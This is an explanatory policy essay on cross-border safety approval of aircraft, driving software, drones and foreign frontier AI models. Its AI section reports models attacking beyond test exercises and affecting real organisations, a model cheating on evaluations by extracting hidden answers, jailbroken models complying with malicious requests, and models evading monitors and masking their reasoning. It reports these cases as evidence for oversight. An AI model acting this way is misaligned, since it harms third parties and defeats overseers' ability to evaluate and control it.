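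Comac has meanwhile sold to buyers who depend less on EASA approval. According to Wu, airlines in Indonesia, Laos and Vietnam fly nine C909s, a smaller Comac jet, and have carried over 700,000 passengers. Regulators in those countries accepted the Chinese design without waiting for European or American approval. The alternative to Western validation for a host country is to trust a different foreign regulator, since none of these countries could certify an airliner alone.

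### Gulfstream, Bombardier and the threat to decertify

The American business jet maker Gulfstream had FAA certificates for four models, the G500 (2018), G600 (2019), G700 (2024) and G800 (2025). Canada's regulator, Transport Canada, had validated none of them by the start of 2026. Gradek told The Canadian Press that the sticking point was fuel freezing in extreme cold. The FAA had exempted Gulfstream from its fuel-icing rule so that it could certify the jets first and deal with the ice later. According to Reynolds (2026), a Canadian Press reporter, the FAA gave the company until the end of 2026 to prove that the fuel systems of the G700 and G800 work in icing conditions. Transport Canada hesitated to do the same. Staff losses and the memory of the MAX crashes also slowed it down. Gradek said that since the crashes, Canadian officials want to go through an American aircraft "like a fine-tooth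 comb".

In late January 2026 President Trump announced that the United States would decertify Canadian-made aircraft, naming Bombardier's Global Express jets, and threatened a 50 per cent tariff until Canada approved the Gulfstreams. *Trump threatens to "decertify" Canadian aircraft*, a trade press report from ch-aviation, noted that he had no direct legal mandate to do so. The FAA had validated the Bombardier jets and issued them American type certificates, so decertification would have meant withdrawing certificates that American owners relied on, with no new safety finding.

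Canada approved the G500 and G600 on 15 February (Morrison, 2026, *Transport Canada certifies Gulfstream G500 and G600 jets*) and the G700 and G800 by 24 February. The transport minister, Steven MacKinnon, denied that American pressure had influenced the decision. Fliegerfaust's *Gulfstream certification*, an aviation blog post, supports him in part. It reports that Transport Canada approved a special condition for the G500 and G600, on flying without normal electrical power, on 10 December 2025, so work was under way before the tariff threat. That evidence covers only the two older models. Canada approved the G700 and G800 some ten months before Gulfstream's deadline for the icing proof, and after years of waiting the approvals came within a month of the threat. Pressure probably decided the timing, even if the engineers had done the work.

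After trade talks collapsed in August, Trump renewed his threat against Bombardier in September, declaring that it could no longer sell in the United States and repeating that Canada had refused to certify Gulfstream jets for ten years. The oldest FAA certificate was about eight years old, and Canada had by then approved all four models. *Trump drops threats against Canadian jet maker Bombardier, citing US jobs* (Shepardson and Lampert, 2026) reports that he dropped the threat in October, after Kansas politicians pointed out that the company employs 1,500 people in Wichita. As of that report, the United States had taken no action against Bombardier, including on the January threat to decertify its aircraft.

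Nobody in this dispute produced evidence that a Canadian aircraft was unsafe. The bilateral system lets a regulator withdraw its trust when the other side's work gets worse, but it has no good defence against a government that uses that trust as leverage in negotiations. Canada's retreat, if it was one, did harm that is hard to measure. The next time Transport Canada validates an American jet quickly, other countries will not know whether it did so because its engineers were satisfied or because the minister was worried about political pressure.

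### The four conditions

Recognition of foreign certificates depends first on shared minimum rules. Without Annex 8, Article 33 would oblige countries to accept whatever another government chose to call airworthy. International rules still leave room for competent regulators to disagree in good faith. In the Gulfstream dispute, the FAA and Transport Canada both saw the icing risk but disagreed about whether an aircraft could fly while the manufacturer worked on the problem.

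The second condition is a stable design. A type certificate covers one fixed configuration, and a manufacturer that changes it significantly must go back to the regulator. The C919, for example, flies with engines from CFM, a Franco-American company, and a Chinese engine is due for certification in 2027 or 2028. Replacing the engines counts as a major design change, according to 于's *C919距离用上国产发动机，又近了一步* (2026), so engineers must again verify the loads on the structure, the airflow over the wing and the engines' compatibility with the flight controls. EASA approval of the present C919 would not cover the version with Chinese engines.

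The third is that somebody checks the regulator. ICAO's audits and the American and European lists check general competence, and they are hardest on small and poor countries. A large regulator with an excellent record can still make a bad decision about one aircraft, and in the MAX case the remedy was a second regulator willing to do its own review. Few countries have a regulator that can do this, and the rest depend on at least two or three strong authorities making their own judgments instead of copying each other.

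Regulators must also share what they learn from accidents. Under Annex 13 of the Convention, the country where an aircraft crashes leads the investigation, and the countries that registered, operated, designed and built it may take part. The investigators should issue a preliminary report within 30 days. This largely worked after the Lion Air crash. The FAA issued an emergency warning on 7 November 2018, and Indonesia's preliminary report followed that month. But in December an internal FAA analysis estimated that the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not fix the software. The estimate became public only a year later, at a hearing in Congress, so other regulators did not have it when they let the MAX keep flying between the two crashes. It might have persuaded them to ground the aircraft.

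## Admitting self-driving cars and pilotless aircraft from abroad

Aviation's recognition system relies on designs that rarely change, but a modern car or drone may get new driving or flying software every few weeks from a company in another country. As a result, host countries approve quite different things.

| Foreign machine | Who decides | What the permission covers |
|---|---|---|
| Car with driver assistance, sold in the EU | One national vehicle authority, then a committee of all member states | The design, and software updates that affect it |
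| Robotaxi service in Abu Dhabi | The emirate's transport regulator | The operator, the area and whether a safety driver must be on board |
| Chinese driving software in a new American car | The US Commerce Department | Who supplied the software, not how safely it drives |
| Civil drone crossing a border | Every country it flies over | The flight and its route |
| Foreign military drone | The host government, by agreement | Whatever the two governments negotiate, such as bases and missions |

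### Type approval and self-certification

In Europe and Japan, an authority approves a type of vehicle before the first sale. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars, and the federal safety agency investigates afterwards and can order a recall.

Under the UN's 1958 agreement on vehicle regulations, member countries that apply the same UN regulation must accept each other's type approvals under it, so a Dutch approval of a headlamp is valid in Japan. The agreement has 62 parties, according to CTV News. The United States, Canada and China belong instead to a 1998 agreement under which countries write technical rules together but do not recognise each other's approvals.

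In June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body that oversees both agreements, adopted the same rules for fully automated driving under each of them. The version under the 1958 agreement is not yet in force. Its parties have until late January 2027, six months after the formal notice of 30 July, to object (United Nations, 2026). The regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them do. That would take at least 13 of the 62 parties, which is unlikely after a unanimous vote.

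The new rules depend much more on judgment than the rules for a headlamp, which passes or fails a measurement. In a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative explained that the new rules rely less on fixed tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its monitoring of cars in use and its safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough). UN News (2026) reports that the system must drive at least as well as a competent human.

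Countries that recognise such an approval therefore trust another authority's judgment of an argument. Switzerland asked whether the regulation's competence requirements for approval authorities also applied to authorities that only receive approvals, and Britain's representative answered that they applied only to authorities that grant approvals. A country with few engineers saves the cost of a laboratory by recognising foreign approvals, but it is poorly equipped to notice a bad one.

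Recognition covers the vehicle, not every use of it. National traffic law still decides whether a car may drive with nobody at the wheel.

### Tesla's route through the Netherlands

The new UN rules do not cover assisted driving, in which a human must keep watching the road. This includes Tesla's supervised software, which steers, brakes and changes lanes on city streets. In late 2026, Tesla renamed the European version from Full Self-Driving (Supervised) to Tesla Assisted Driving.

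Tesla's software did not fit Regulation 171, the UN rules on driver assistance. Traficom, the Finnish transport agency, explains that the current rules allow hands-off driving on motorways, but Tesla's system also allows it on other roads and can adapt its speed to the surrounding traffic. Gouweleeuw and Mostert (2026), in *ADAS L2 developments*, a presentation from the Dutch vehicle authority RDW, give a more basic reason. Older systems have separate parts for sensing, planning and acting, while Tesla's type of system is "end-to-end", meaning that one large machine-learning model turns sensor data directly into driving commands. Engineers cannot always hold such a model to a specific limit, and the same test may not produce the same result twice.

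Tesla used Article 39 of the EU's 2018 type-approval regulation, an exemption for new technology that conflicts with existing rules. *Chapter VII New Technologies or New Concepts* requires the manufacturer to explain the conflict, describe measures that provide at least an equivalent level of safety, and prove this with test results. A national authority may then grant provisional approval valid only in its own country. Ford had already used Article 39 for hands-free motorway driving.

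Electrek (2026) reports that the testing programme covered more than 1.6 million kilometres on EU roads, 13,000 rides with customers and 4,500 track scenarios, and that Tesla's documents addressed over 400 requirements. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* gives the distance as 1.8 million kilometres. RDW also ran more than 1,000 tests on tracks and public roads, and its data experts reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis. The assessment took over 18 months.

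In April 2026 RDW granted the provisional approval for a driver assistance system, not a self-driving car. RDW first described the system as safer than other driver assistance systems, but by June it was calling it "at least as safe". Article 39 requires only equivalence, so the weaker claim is legally sufficient. RDW has not published the data behind either claim, citing commercial confidentiality. *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026), from the Brussels road safety organisation ETSC, objects that a committee could extend a single national approval to the whole Union in a private meeting.

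The record since approval cannot settle the argument. In June RDW reported that nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres with the system in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". Dutch roads have very roughly one death per 200 million kilometres, so an ordinary fleet would probably also have had no deaths over that distance. The figure is some evidence against frequent serious failures, but little evidence about rare ones.

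Other member states could accept the Dutch approval simply by informing RDW in writing. Lithuania did so first, and Estonia followed, according to ETSC's *Lithuania and Estonia authorise Tesla FSD with Belgium and Greece fast-tracking* (2026). Denmark and Belgium came next. According to The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026), Italy is the most populous country to begin a rollout. An Estonian official told Just Auto that the country had worried about speeding but approved the system because drivers remain responsible, which settles who is liable for speeding but does not prevent it.

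Larger countries held out and won more concessions. Drivers could originally set Tesla's system to exceed the speed limit by up to 50 per cent. After pressure from France, Germany and others, Tesla cut this to 10 per cent and tightened its monitoring of drivers. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that RDW approved the changes in November. Tesla could sell to Lithuanians without satisfying France, but it could not win an EU-wide vote that way.

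The EU vote on Tesla's assisted-driving system may take place on 15 December. Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65 per cent of the population. France will vote in favour, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). Germany's transport minister backed approval in October, according to Stan's *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15*, counts 12 countries with national approvals, home to about 28.7 per cent of the EU's population. Adding France and Germany would bring the total to 14 countries and roughly 62 per cent, just short of both thresholds. Countries that approved the system nationally need not vote for it at EU level, and Estonia, for one, had not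 decided.

If the Commission refuses authorisation, RDW must revoke the provisional approval six months later. Under Article 39, cars built under that approval could still go on sale or enter service in the countries that had accepted it. The article does not address downloaded features, so it is unclear whether owners would keep them. An authorisation would last at least three years, and the Commission would have to propose changes to the UN regulation. Those changes are some way off, since even the amendments that the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026) supported in June required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel outside highways when the system starts a manoeuvre itself.

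### Who checks the next version

A type approval would be of little use if Tesla could then change the software without review. UN rules on software updates require a carmaker to have an audited process for identifying updates that affect an approved feature. It must submit those updates to the approval authority before release, but can release others, such as a new music player, without approval. For Tesla, Gouweleeuw and Mostert add a check of how each update affects the exemptions. The November change to the speed margin went through RDW this way.

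The weak point is that the manufacturer decides which software updates need new approval. This is harder with an end-to-end model, because retraining it to handle roundabouts better may also change how it behaves near cyclists. Monitoring gives RDW some protection, and it has raised Tesla's mandatory reporting from once a year to once a month. RDW also warns that the American and European versions of the software are not comparable, so a good or bad record in Texas says little about how the software will perform in Rotterdam.

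Monitoring is less thorough outside the Netherlands. At a working group meeting in July, Switzerland asked whether RDW would analyse the data for countries that adopt its approval. RDW answered that it would contact a country's authorities if a situation arose there. ETSC wants countries to investigate crashes involving these systems as they do aviation accidents and publish the findings, because a software fault affects every car that runs the same version. ETSC's proposal seems right, and it matters most for countries that accepted the approval without doing their own tests.

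### Permits for foreign robotaxis

A robotaxi company sells rides instead of cars, so a city can control it through the permit for the service. Abu Dhabi's transport regulator has done this in stages. WeRide, a Chinese company, began carrying passengers there in 2021 with safety staff on board, and the regulator widened the area over the following years. In November 2025 the regulator allowed WeRide and Baidu, the Chinese search company, to charge for rides in cars with nobody at the wheel. This approach lets one office see a company's local record before relaxing a condition.

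Waymo, the American robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, announced in October 2025 that it would expand to London. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the British government separately authorises the vehicle as self-driving, licenses the operator of cars that have no human in charge, and issues permits for passenger services. A service permit names the area and the vehicles, lasts up to five years, and in London requires the consent of Transport for London, which licenses the city's taxis. The government planned to start issuing these permits in 2026, ahead of the full scheme in 2027.

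Abu Dhabi's method is quicker and suits a government that wants the industry. Under the British scheme, an operator needs both a national safety finding and the city's consent. Both places require local permission. Several million driverless kilometres in Phoenix or Wuhan are useful evidence, but they don't give an operator the right to carry a passenger in London.

### Chinese software in American cars, American cars in China

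The US Commerce Department has used its general power over foreign technology to keep out some vehicle software regardless of its safety record. A rule it published in January 2025 bans two kinds of passenger-vehicle technology if they come from companies that China or Russia owns, controls or has jurisdiction over. These are connectivity systems, which link a car to outside networks, and software that can do all the driving.

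| From | What the rule bars |
|---|---|
| Model year 2027 | Connectivity and automated driving software with a Chinese or Russian link, and new connected cars from makers under Chinese or Russian control |
| Model year 2030 | Connectivity hardware with such a link |
| 1 January 2029 | The same hardware, if it has no model year |

Manufacturers under Chinese control face US restrictions even on cars they build in America. Volvo Cars, majority-owned by China's Geely, could need special authorisation to sell the cars it makes in South Carolina. However, a Chinese-built body does not in itself rule a car out. Waymo's newest robotaxi starts as a van from the Chinese maker Zeekr, and Waymo adds its own connectivity and driving software in the United States.

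The rule exempts software that existed before 17 March 2026, provided that no company with a Chinese or Russian link alters it afterwards. This is sensible because the concern is continuing access to the car through updates. However, the ban on driving software does not cover driver assistance like Tesla's, which also controls the steering and brakes. A malicious update to that software could be dangerous even though a human is supposed to be watching.

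China restricts what foreign cars may record. Its authorities treat a car that collects coordinates, road images and laser scans as a surveying device, and a foreign carmaker must use a licensed Chinese company for the surveying. Rules on automotive data, in force since October 2021, require companies to keep important data in the country and pass a security assessment before exporting it. Important data includes data on traffic around military sites and video of a car's surroundings that shows faces or number plates.

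Elon Musk told investors in January 2025 that China would not let Tesla send training video abroad and the United States would not let it train its assisted driving software in China. Tesla used publicly available videos of Chinese roads instead. Claims Journal reports that Tesla began releasing the software to some cars in China on 4 December 2026, while Musk was still expecting regulatory approval that month.

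### Pilotless aircraft over another country

Article 8 of the Chicago Convention forbids flying an aircraft without a pilot over another member's territory without its special authorisation, and the operator must follow the terms of that authorisation. ICAO applies this rule to any aircraft with no pilot on board, even if a pilot controls it from the ground. An ordinary airliner's certificate of airworthiness meets much of what is required to admit it abroad, whereas a drone needs separate authorisation from every country on its route.

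Until recently there were few international certificates for pilotless aircraft. ICAO's main standards for operating remotely piloted aircraft across borders, and the matching airworthiness standards, began to apply on 26 November 2026. They are meant for larger aircraft that share controlled airspace with airliners, not for hobby drones.

Suppose a cargo company in Country A wants to fly a remotely piloted freighter to Country B. Country A approves the aircraft's design, including the ground station and the radio link, and certifies the operator. The remote pilot also needs a licence. The company then applies to Country B, normally at least seven days before the flight, and describes the route, the control link, the location of each ground station and what the aircraft will do if the link fails. Country B can rely on the foreign certificates, which saves it most of the engineering work,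 but it may still refuse the flight or impose conditions, such as a route over the sea. It may also consider the pilot's location, because its inspectors have no authority over a ground station in a third country.

Two governments can replace case-by-case permission with a standing agreement. For smaller commercial drones, the EU has simplified approval by having an operator from outside the Union deal with the authority of the first member state where it plans to fly.

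ICAO's new standards cover aircraft with a remote pilot who can intervene, but not fully autonomous aircraft, which make their own decisions without one. A host country that admits a fully autonomous aircraft has to write its own safety conditions.

### Drones that belong to a foreign state

Under Article 3 of the Convention, a military, customs or police aircraft may not fly over or land in another country without that country's authorisation, "by special agreement or otherwise". ICAO's certificates do not apply to these aircraft, so the host has no outside safety finding to recognise. The host can ask the foreign military for evidence, but the military may refuse.

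Missing documentation can keep even a friendly government from approving a foreign-designed aircraft. Germany ordered the Euro Hawk, a surveillance drone based on an American design, for its air force. It cancelled the programme in 2013, when officials estimated that clearing the aircraft for European airspace could cost up to €600 million more. The American side had not given the German certifiers all the technical documents they needed.

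When a foreign military flies its own drones from a host's territory, the permission is usually part of a wider defence agreement. The United States flew Reaper drones from a base near Agadez in Niger under such an agreement. In March 2024 Niger's military government, which had taken power the previous summer, cancelled the agreement and called recent American flights illegal. Niger needed no safety finding to do this, and its decision ended permission for every American drone in the country at once. American forces left by mid-September, about six months later.

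## Judging a frontier model run by a foreign firm

When a hospital uses a foreign frontier model over the internet, the model stays on the provider's computers. Unlike a foreign car, which officials in Country B can send to a test track, the model can be examined only as far as the provider allows, and what officials can learn depends on the kind of access they get.

### Five levels of access

| Access | What a tester can learn | What stays hidden |
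|---|---|---|
| Public service | How the finished product answers ordinary users, in any language | What the model could do without its safeguards, and often which version answered |
| Early access | The same, in time to change or delay a launch | Whether the provider alters the model between the test and the launch |
| Safeguards reduced | What the model can do, and tries to do, when nothing blocks it | How well the safeguards protect real users |
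| Internal documents | How the provider trained the model, what its own tests found and how its staff use it | Whatever the provider leaves out |
| Weights | How a fixed copy behaves in repeated tests, including after retraining to bring out hidden abilities | How the provider's own service, with its filters and tools, will behave |

Country B can test the public service without anyone's permission. These tests are useful for judging a hospital chatbot, because patients will use the model in the same form. But the tests cannot start until the model is on sale, and the provider may close the testers' account if they ask too many questions about poisons.

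Testers ask for reduced safeguards because a filter that withstands two weeks of testing may fail against an attacker who has months. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had this kind of access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that the testers switched off the model's cyber classifiers, which block forbidden hacking. They then gave it cybersecurity exercises in which other AI models simulated the whole environment, so no real computer was at risk. GPT-6 Astra attempted attacks outside the exercise more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 had. A test of the public service would probably have missed much of this behaviour, because the classifiers are meant to block it. For the same reason, a hospital cannot use the result to estimate how often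 the product on sale would misbehave.

No closed provider routinely hands its weights to a foreign government, although the European Commission can now demand access to them. A government can download open-weight models without asking the provider. In September 2025 CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that it had downloaded and run on its own servers. When testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Because CAISI is an American agency judging a Chinese rival, a host government might want to check its findings, which it can do by downloading the same models and testing them itself.

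### What testers got before recent launches

AISI was founded in November 2023 and had studied more than 30 frontier systems in two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025). *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI's pre-launch tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, but stresses that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model and depends on companies' goodwill. CAISI has had voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since August 2024, and later that year it and AISI jointly tested new models from both companies.

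Private testers publish more about how much time they get for testing. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects the figures up to April 2026. METR, an American nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, publishes later figures in its own reports.

| Model | Tester | Time | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | First version four weeks before launch |
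| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | First version on 4 November, first findings ten days later |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | Eight days | Two versions from before release |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | METR | Ten business days | Remote access with visible reasoning, and some internal information |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | METR | Ten business days | Remote access |

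Ten business days can be enough to run a test but not to design a new one, and in 2026 METR's existing tests were too easy. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities without harder ones. With GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had access to the final version, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer, so its score depended heavily on how METR counted the cheating. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had included the difficulty of measurement in the title of METR's quarterly update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

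METR relied more on what Anthropic told it than on its own tests when it assessed Mythos 5.1. Its main new evidence was scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic employee (METR, 2026). METR had its deepest access to a company in October 2026. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated from internal data that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. An outsider could not have made that estimate using a public chatbot. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from other developers, so a foreign official can read the conclusion but cannot check it.

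An official should also check who could edit a report. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary on Opus 5.5, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the one on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR discloses this, and there is no sign that either company changed a finding. A larger problem for Country B is that the reports address questions other than its own. METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 on five tasks to judge whether it would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. The summary did not assess alignment (whether the model's aims match what its developers intend), and it has no bearing on how the model would advise a patient with chest pain.

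### When the home country or the test itself gets in the way

On 22 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) says the White House had reportedly asked both companies not to give these models to Britain's AISI until American authorities had tested them. It adds that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute. *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) says the White House wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. The American organisation METR published its summary on Opus 5.5 on launch day.

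The administration had dropped the request by 11 October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cites the Telegraph. AISI regained access but could lose it again. If a White House request can cost Britain, a close ally with three years of testing experience, its early access, Country B's approval system should not depend on having any.

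Testing can also do harm. In a cybersecurity exercise for Claude Mythos 5, AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as it usually did at the time, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs (21 per cent) the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be between about 11 and 35 per cent. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI tightened internet controls, began monitoring tests in real time and redesigned them, with help from Britain's national cybersecurity agency, before resuming most of its work around 1 October. A country without a comparable agency should probably not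 run such tests.

### Models that are harder to monitor

A common safeguard for AI agents is a second program, often another language model, that reviews an agent's actions and written reasoning and stops it before it does damage. A hospital that lets an agent update patient records would want such a monitor. On 2 December 2026 AISI published a study of how well this works, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). During AISI's tests of new models, the team tracked the properties that make monitoring possible and found many weakening, some faster than it had expected.

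An accompanying AISI post, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and that they have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. When testers told recent models to escape from weak simulated enclosures, the models more often evaded a monitor that saw only their actions. Because testers prompted the behaviour, these results measure what models can do, not how often they do it unprompted. Even so, a host should treat a safety case that relies on reading a model's reasoning as valid only for the version tested.

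### Certifying countries instead of companies

Country B cannot test everything alone. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries with bodies like AISI. If each of the eleven wanted two weeks with an unguarded model, one after another, a launch would wait 22 weeks. The provider could serve them in parallel, but it would then have to protect more unguarded copies. Countries will have to share some results, and whom to trust is still an open question.

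*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) argues that hosts should trust countries that an international body has checked. Its proposed International AI Organization would set minimum standards and certify that a country has put them into law and can enforce them. It would not certify companies or models. National regulators would license the companies, which keeps foreign inspectors, who might carry secrets home, out of the most advanced laboratories. The paper suggests licences for models trained with more than 10^24 operations (a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk), for the firms that train them and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.

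Member countries would enforce certification by refusing to import AI products, or goods made with AI, if any of that AI came from an uncertified country. They could also refuse to export advanced chips to uncertified countries. In the strongest version, a country must write these bans into its own law to keep its certificate.

If Country A stopped inspecting its AI companies and lost its certificate, each of its trading partners would ordinarily prefer to leave the burden of punishing it to others. Under this proposal, the punishment would be automatic because Country B's law would already bar Country A's chatbots. A government that wanted to spare Country A would have to either persuade other countries to change the international rules or give up its own certificate. Trager and colleagues note that some shipping rules already work this way.

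Much of the plan has precedents. For example, to protect sea turtles, the United States certifies countries before it imports their wild-caught shrimp. The World Trade Organization's judges found that programme discriminatory in 1998 but accepted a more flexible version in 2001. This suggests that trade law can allow import bans based on another country's regulation if a government applies them even-handedly.

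Trager and colleagues raise several objections to their own proposal. The great powers all wanted safe aviation, but their interests in AI diverge, and some governments might use the organisation to learn what rival laboratories can do. Good standards may require knowledge of the newest methods, which the leading states will not share. Software is harder to stop at a border than physical goods. If one of a few key markets left, others might follow until the strong version of the proposal collapsed.

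Two further difficulties have become clearer since 2023. First, the proposal presumes that countries with advanced AI industries would by then have begun to regulate them, probably through licences and liability. The United States has no general licensing law for frontier models, and The Straits Times notes that President Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for binding safety requirements, though his position may be shifting. An honest auditor might therefore have to refuse the United States a certificate. Second, Country B would then have to ban the models its hospitals, banks and ministries use, with only Chinese models as a ready replacement, and it seems unlikely to do so. The threat of a ban works on small exporters but hardly at all on the United States and China, the two countries that matter most.

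The other difficulty is that a regulator certified as competent can still misjudge a particular product, as the FAA did with the 737 MAX.

For a small country, the most useful part of Trager and colleagues' plan is a more modest provision that would let a state without experts ask the organisation to monitor firms on its behalf, while the state kept the power to punish them. Aviation has a version of this. After an audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train its inspectors.

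Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, prefer a treaty under which a network of national AI institutes audits both the models and the developers' security and management, and can pause development if the risk is unacceptable. This would better address the Boeing 737 MAX problem, because someone other than the home regulator would examine each model. It would also require the leading states to let foreign auditors into their laboratories, which Trager and colleagues designed their proposal to avoid.

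### What the institutes do together now

Nine national governments and the EU launched the institutes' international network in San Francisco in November 2024. Its joint tests have served more to compare testing methods than to judge models. In the first, several institutes tested the same open model, Meta's Llama 3.1, to find out why different testers get different results. The second, published in June 2025, used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu, on two open-weight models. Safeguards held up better in some languages than in others, and automated graders did not always agree with human reviewers. A third test examined agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and hacking.

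The second exercise matters most to a host like Country B because it is direct evidence that a pass in English does not carry over to other languages, and that a country cannot safely rely on software validated in English to grade answers in its own language.

No government has agreed to treat a result from another country's institute as its own. Britain's AISI signed an agreement with Australia's institute in May 2026 on good evaluation practice and sharing research findings, and Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on AI safety in June, according to AISI. These are useful for learning how to test models, but they do not oblige Australia to accept British findings or Britain to share unpublished ones.

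### Aviation's conditions applied to models

Countries' recognition of each other's aircraft certificates depends on shared minimum rules, a stable design, checks on the regulator and prompt sharing of accident findings. Frontier models do not fully meet any of these conditions.

There is no agreed minimum standard for frontier models. The treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review would start regulating models at anything from 10^21 to 10^25 training operations, a ten-thousandfold range. Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that the same system can count as low-risk in one country and high-risk in another. Many existing standards might fill the gap. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, refer to a collection of more than 1,400 related to AI, but report that firms are unsure which to follow. Scholefield and colleagues also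 quote AISI's 2024 statement that evaluations could not yet act as a "certification" of safety. A host country can therefore treat a foreign institute's test report as evidence about some dangers, but not as proof that a model is safe.

A frontier model's design is not stable either. METR published its summary on Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 and its summary on Mythos 5.1 twelve weeks later, on 1 September, whereas a type certificate can cover an airliner's design for decades. Wasi and colleagues note that even an unchanged model may respond unexpectedly to a kind of prompt that nobody tried at certification.

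Most institutes are not regulators, and the European AI Office is the only exception Schwab and colleagues found. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that the institute does not seek to impose requirements on developers and hopes agreed practices will later inform formal standards. Nobody audits the institutes as ICAO audits aviation authorities. An institute that depends on goodwill also has a reason to soften harsh findings, though AISI's blunt reports on GPT-6 Astra and on its own accident suggest that it has so far resisted doing so.

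Incident reports come late and by no fixed route. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report the false tip to the Philadelphia police, a delay the police called unacceptable. According to The Straits Times, a new White House task force did not say until 9 October 2026 that American developers must report security incidents, and this does not mean they must tell Country B. The inquiry into AISI's accident came closest to aviation practice. The institute published its own report on 4 August, and eighty days later, on 23 October, Anthropic and AISI published further analyses of why the model had behaved as it did. Under Annex 13, investigators should produce a preliminary report on an air crash within thirty days.

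So Country B has no foreign certificate it could recognise, but validation is still possible. Its officials can read the foreign findings, accept the parts that answer their questions, and do a limited review of the rest.

### Trade clauses on source code

Trade agreements limit when an official can demand source code in such a review. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada that took effect in 2020 bars each government from demanding a company's source code, or an algorithm expressed in that code, as a condition of importing, selling or using its software. A regulator or court may still require the code for a specific investigation, inspection, examination or proceeding if it protects the code from unauthorised disclosure. A rule that every foreign chatbot provider must deposit its code before launch would probably break the agreement, but a regulator could still order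 one provider to hand over its code after a series of dangerous answers.

Older clauses are less helpful to regulators. The clause in the CPTPP, a 2018 Pacific trade agreement, covers only mass-market software and not software for critical infrastructure. It has no such exception for investigations, so a government might have to rely on the general exceptions for protecting health or public order. The agreement between the EU and Britain makes clear that the general exceptions can cover certification procedures.

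Trade-agreement clauses that protect source code restrict AI testing less than they appear to. Source code is text that programmers write, but most of a frontier model's behaviour comes from its weights, and it is doubtful whether weights count as source code or as an algorithm expressed in it. No trade panel appears to have ruled on the point. Asking for early access, reduced safeguards, test results or a user account for the regulator does not require access to source code. A country negotiating a new agreement should still ask for an exception that covers approval before launch as well as investigations afterwards.

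### A country of 20 million

Country B is a hypothetical country with 20 million people, an official language that few outsiders speak, and an AI office with a dozen staff. Its public hospitals want to use a foreign chatbot, built on a frontier model, that answers patients' questions over the internet.

The office should accept foreign evidence on whether the model can help somebody make a biological weapon or break into a network, because the answer is the same in Country B as elsewhere and testing requires secure laboratories and specialists. It can reasonably ask for two reports from testers in different countries, because a home government can put pressure on a tester. Each report should name the exact version tested, the tester's access and time, and anyone who could edit the text. If no outside tester examined the model before launch, the office can ask for the provider's own safety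 report and limit the chatbot to answering questions, with no power to book appointments or change records.

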